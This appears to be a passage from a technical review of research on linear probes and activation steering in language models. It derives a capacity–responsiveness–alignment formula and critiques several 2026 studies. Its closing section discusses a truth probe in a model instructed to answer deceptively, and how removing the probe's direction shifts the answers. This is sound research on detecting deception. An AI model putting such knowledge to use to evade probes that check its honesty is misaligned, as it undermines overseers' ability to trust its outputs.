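Nadaf also ran a control that Billa's probes lack. A nonlinear probe put the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time. A second probe, trained after shuffling which object had which colour, scored 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colours that a probe can score this high by listing the most frequent ones. The first probe's high score was therefore no evidence that the activations contained an object's colour.

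### Detecting medical errors without correcting them

In factual completion, we can name the token that steering should make more likely. Correcting a long chain of reasoning is harder, because the same vector must help with many different questions. Liu (2026) tried this in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and questions from medical exams. The model answered each question ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens, as nearly all were. The label describes a pattern of results, not its cause.

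A linear probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have been right 66.7 per cent of the time. The probe correctly classified only 34 per cent of the overthinking cases and 90 per cent of the other errors, for a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. Liu's abstract gives 71.6 as the balanced accuracy, which must be a slip. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, at 81.5 per cent.

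Liu then tried 29 fixed ways of steering on 1,273 test questions, using differences in means, probe directions, several layers at once, and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy, and several lowered it. The vectors were strong enough to affect the output. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers, but without a net gain in correct answers.

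Liu's explanation is that the signal for overthinking is entangled with computation that the model needs. To measure this, Liu took three vectors, each pointing from one kind of error towards correct answers, and averaged them to get a shared direction v̄. The *specificity ratio* of a vector v is the share of its squared length at right angles to v̄:

s = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖²,

where proj(v) is the part of v along v̄. For overthinking it was 0.119, so 88 per cent of the signal was shared.

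This ratio mainly reflects how similar the three vectors are, which is natural because all three point towards correct answers. For three vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosine similarities all equal c, the ratio is 2(1 − c)/3. The average similarity here was 0.82, which gives 0.12. Liu contrasts this with a ratio of 0.999 for refusal, a behaviour that the same code did steer. But refusal was not one of the three vectors in the average, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction, which no one would expect to steer well, would also have a ratio close to 1.

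Two interventions provide better evidence for entanglement. Adding the shared direction to every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered it by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had no such effect. The model evidently uses something along these directions. Liu acknowledges, though, that the overthinking direction might be part of correct reasoning rather than a separate signal that overlaps with it.

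Timing may also explain why steering failed. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe for overthinking reached 54.4 per cent balanced accuracy, barely above chance. Most of the signal appears while the model is writing. The probe may therefore detect traces of a mistake already made, and subtracting those traces wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake. Vectors from the end of the question didn't help either, but there was little signal there to build them from.

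Liu also reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question, but does not describe how this was calculated. Taken at face value, this means the probe can't pick out the questions on which steering would help. We can't infer much about why, because steering may mostly reshuffle answers to difficult questions, which would leave no consistent benefit for any measure to predict.

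A diagnosis based on Billa's profile is weaker still. Liu's A_lin is the accuracy of a threshold along the overthinking direction (58.6 per cent), and A_mlp is the accuracy of a linear probe (81.5 per cent). The gap between them shows that one linear direction classifies better than another, as in the example of two Gaussian classes. It doesn't involve the output layer. Liu also passed the overthinking direction through the output layer and got unrelated tokens such as "Knight", but Nadaf's function vectors steered well even though they gave unrelated tokens too.

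A small nonlinear network that computed a different shift for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct answers wrong. The gain is some evidence that using a fixed vector was part of the problem, but it is a single result and smaller than the 3.4-point variation in the unsteered model's accuracy between runs.

The activations were more useful for deciding when not to trust an answer. Liu trained another probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. On the test questions it had an AUROC of 0.610, slightly better than measures based on the model's output probabilities. Keeping only the 60 per cent of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3 per cent. Filtering answers this way doesn't require a way to correct the rejected ones.

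## Fifty concepts in four language models: what gives a direction its effect

The logit lens gives one score for a whole layer, but the same vector at the same layer can steer one prompt well and fail on another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) derive a formula for how much pushing along a vector raises a concept's probability on a single prompt. The formula multiplies three factors, which they measured for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

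### Deriving the three factors

Let h be an activation, z the logits that the remaining layers compute from it, and p the resulting probabilities of the possible next tokens. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is then

P = Σ rᵢpᵢ.

Adding a small vector v to h changes the logits by about u = Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to h. The probabilities then change by

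Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), with ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ.

So a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average ū. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

ΔP ≈ Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Cov(r, u),

the covariance of r and u over tokens drawn with probabilities p. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, which gives the formula:

ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv).

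The first factor, *capacity*, measures how strongly the push changes the output, whichever tokens it favours. It is zero if all logits rise equally, because the probabilities then stay the same. The second, *responsiveness*, measures how much the concept's probability can rise in the given context. Since r contains only zeros and ones, σ(r) equals √(P(1 − P)), which is largest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third, *alignment*, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it does the reverse.

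### An example with three tokens

Suppose that the only possible next tokens are "green", "blue" and "red", and that the concept is green. A push raises their logits by 1, 0 and 2. Its effect in three contexts is:

| Probabilities of green, blue, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.12 |
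| 0.002, 0.873, 0.125 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.05 | +0.0015 |

When "red" is already likely, the push makes "green" less likely even though it raises the logit for "green" as much as before. The push has almost no effect when "green" starts out very unlikely.

Responsiveness is only nine times lower in the last row than in the first, but the effect is 80 times smaller, because alignment has fallen ninefold too. The two factors aren't independent. We can also write the effect as

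ΔP ≈ P(1 − P) · (u_c − u_o),

where u_c is the average logit change of the concept's tokens and u_o that of all the others. Dividing by P(1 − P) gives the change in the concept's log-odds, which is 0.75 in both the first and the last row. Responsiveness therefore limits steering only if we measure it in probabilities. The steerability slope of Tan and colleagues measures log-odds, so a vector can have a steep slope on a question and hardly change what the model writes.

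The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small pushes. In the first context, the full push raises "green" from 0.20 to 0.27, whereas the formula gives 0.32. A push twice as strong lowers it to 0.19, because "red" becomes dominant. In a real model, J also changes as the activation moves, which adds further error.

### Concepts as lists of tokens

Shafran and Geva had GPT-4.1 mini write examples of concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. It completed 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. They used 243 of the openings to compute a difference in means and a linear probe at five depths in each model, and scaled all vectors to length one.

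The same sentences determined r. A token counts as expressing a concept if it appears at least once in the concept's completions and never in the neutral ones. This definition is crude, because a sentence about trust that mentions a bridge can put "bridge" on the list for trust, and a single neutral sentence containing "trust" would remove "trust" from it. The instructions also asked for "specific" sentences when the concept had to appear but not for the neutral ones, so all 50 lists may lean towards concrete words. If they do, anything that makes concrete words more likely would seem to promote every concept.

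### Low factors in ordinary text

In the main experiment, they took 16,000 web excerpts, added a concept's difference in means at one of the last eight positions, and measured the change in P at the last position. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84 per cent less when only capacity was low and 95 per cent less when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, and when all three factors were low there was practically no effect.

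These results were almost inevitable as long as the approximation holds, because a product with a small factor is small. The percentages mainly reflect how much each factor varies across ordinary text. Responsiveness has the larger effect, which makes sense because a concept's probability can easily differ a hundredfold between contexts.

A second experiment is better evidence that the formula is useful. At each step of writing, Shafran and Geva computed ΔP for adding the vector at each position so far, and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest values. A language model rated the texts for the concept and for fluency. Steering the highest quarter scored better than steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44 per cent on average, while steering the lowest quarter scored 16 per cent worse than random. The language model rated whole sentences, so the improvement can't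 come only from which tokens are on the list.

Their example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" shows most clearly why position matters. They added the vector for green at different positions and computed the effect on the next word. Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the vector at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last position. This fits the suspicion that some factual steering fails because it changes the wrong position.

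### A few dozen sensitive directions

The square of capacity is vᵀGv, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

For a push of strength α, this number times α²/2 approximates the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Along 64 random directions, the approximation was close to the actual divergence, so it is good for estimating the size of the output change.

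The eigenvalues λᵢ of G show how the sensitivity is distributed over directions. The effective number of directions is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

which is 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about one per cent of the dimensions. Some of this concentration comes from the output rather than from the layers in between: if only five tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, G can have at most about four sizeable eigenvalues. But the number rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. The output probabilities are the same whichever layer we start from, so the layers in between must contribute too.

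The difference in means had 90.4 per cent more capacity than a random direction and 26.4 per cent more than a probe. A user can make up for the probe's lower capacity by steering about a quarter harder, so capacity alone doesn't explain why the difference in means steered so much better than probes in AxBench. The parts of a probe that have little effect at low strength may start to do damage when we scale up the whole vector.

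Shafran and Geva also tested whether the limit that responsiveness describes applies to stronger, more realistic pushes. When the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that tokens gained went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions gave the same pattern, so it comes from the context rather than the concept vector. The limit is fairly loose, though, because 2.5 per cent of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, enough to include many words for most concepts.

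### Uniform regions, changing effects

To test whether one direction is best in every context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction with the highest alignment separately for each context, using eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to one another. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had less than 10% of the alignment of the context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in late layers.

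These results are strong evidence that the *best* direction varies, but weaker evidence that no single direction works well. In the earlier example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) are almost at right angles, but their shared direction (1, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with both, so it would be a better compromise than using either vector in place of the other. A fairer test would average the best directions over many contexts and test that average on new contexts.

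The Jacobian lens averages over contexts to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from the use of that word in one prompt, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of what averaging loses. If the output responds to one direction in the same way everywhere, and to another with a sign that flips from context to context, the average contains only the consistent response, so the second direction disappears from the lens even if its effects are strong.

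Steering can therefore have uneven effects even when a concept is homogeneous. Suppose that adding a concept moves every activation by exactly the same vector b, so that directional agreement is 1. Steering with b can still have a different effect in each context, because J and p differ. In the three-token example, the effect varied even though J was the same throughout. Such differences between contexts could be why one of Braun's datasets was hard to steer even though its activation differences agreed well.

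Conversely, a concept whose activations form several clusters, as those for toxicity may, can still have one effective direction if the later layers respond to what the clusters share. Reliable steering with one vector therefore depends on how uniformly the later layers respond as well as on how uniform the activations are. Measuring directional agreement for the same 50 concepts would show how often these two kinds of uniformity differ.

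### A perfect detector that pushes the wrong way

Negative alignment can occur even if a vector detects a concept perfectly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. The difference in means separated the two kinds of question without error. When they added it to make the model treat a place as invented, the model instead refused less often and made up more answers. For output format, however, a single direction detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code-block markers, and adding that direction removed the markers from every answer.

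They also asked whether the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction predicts steerability, and concluded that it does not. In four models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, which they interpret as a regularity of language models. I think their word lists explain most of this similarity. They built each direction by averaging the output-layer rows for one list of words and subtracting the average for another. "I" is in the positive list for both directions, "The" is in the negative list for both, and "It" is in the positive list for one and the negative list for the other. If all the rows had equal length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

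### Causal probes

A *causal probe* is a linear probe restricted to sensitive directions. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged G over the training texts, including effects on up to seven later tokens, and took the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained a probe in the ordinary way, except that they projected it back onto these directions after every update.

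In the steering test, each model continued 16 neutral openings at 14 strengths, with the best strength chosen on openings not used for scoring. The median steering score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. Most of the gain came from clearer expression of the concept, not from better fluency. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, so much of an ordinary probe's direction comes from differences that barely affect the output.

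The restriction may also help because a probe with 128 free numbers instead of about 4,000 has less room to fit quirks of the training data. A ridge penalty has a similar effect, and it also brings the probe closer to the difference in means, which often steered about as well as the causal probes. Restricting a probe to the 128 directions in which activations vary most would be a good control. If that probe steered equally well, there would be no need to compute Jacobians.

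High capacity doesn't guarantee the intended effect either, because it includes any change in the output, intended or not. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the 15 directions in which a steering loss curves most sharply. The main term of the matrix they used has the same form as G. They then steered with only the part of the difference in means that lay along these directions. This worked against the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. That part was only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, but removing it improved free-text steering in all 25 comparisons.

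Keeping the most sensitive directions improves causal probes, but removing them improves differences in means. One possible reason is that a probe learns from labels which of its 128 directions to use, and may learn to give little weight to the 15 most erratic. The reversal is also less surprising because on three of the four tasks, the whole difference in means already pointed the wrong way at most layers.

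### The cylindrical hypothesis

For a given prompt, let the *axis* be the displacement from its activation to that of a fluent version with the concept. Any steering vector is the sum of a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the variation between prompts to the perpendicular part. They propose that the part along the axis drives the change towards the concept, while the perpendicular part speeds up or holds back that change, depending on its direction. The directions that speed it up form a *sensitive sector*, which differs from prompt to prompt.

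They argue that the sector is unpredictable because a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a plane, for example, the displacement (1, 1) could be one unit each of two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a larger amount of a third concept along the diagonal. The axis is the same in both cases, but a sideways push would affect different concepts in each.

Their tests used 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. A larger perpendicular part made the concept appear at lower steering strengths, but the text also became incoherent sooner. The hypothesis predicts this, but a larger perpendicular part also makes the vector longer, and any longer vector would probably have the same effect. A random perpendicular part of equal length would be a useful control. In another test, prompts with similar axes were no more alike in the strength at which the concept first appeared (a correlation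 of −0.034). That is consistent with an unpredictable sector, although noise in the measured strengths would also bring the correlation closer to zero.

Favourable and unfavourable sectors can arise in any smooth network, without a special geometry. The effect of a small push is approximately linear, so unless the slope is zero, half of the perpendicular directions help and the opposite half hurt. The three-factor formula also suggests that the sector is predictable. Gao and colleagues show only that we can't infer it from the axis and the steering vector alone. Someone who also computes J and p for the prompt can calculate the sign of a small push's effect in advance, much as Shafran and Geva did to choose positions.

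### Removing a truth direction

Despite all these ways to fail, some directions found by probes do affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively whether factual statements were true or false. The probe's direction t distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then removed it at layer 20 by replacing each activation h with

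h − (h · t)t,

where t has length one. This changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of the statements.

To find out what produced the effect, they split the activations into sparse autoencoder units and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 units best aligned with the probe changed about 7 per cent of the answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for random units. Choosing units that ranked high on both alignment and the gradient of the True-versus-False logit difference raised this to 12 per cent, while choosing by gradient alone gave 5 per cent. To first order, the effect of removing a unit is its activity times its gradient, so removing an inactive unit has no effect, however steep its gradient. Removing a set of units chosen for both activity and alignment changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, almost as many as the whole direction did.

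The changes didn't make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 units that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. This suggests that the removal pushed all answers towards False, whether or not the statement was true. Removing the whole direction may have the same effect, since setting h · t to zero removes its average value along with the differences between statements. Setting h · t to its average over all statements would remove only the differences. If this still changed many answers, it would be better evidence that the model uses the distinction the probe detects.
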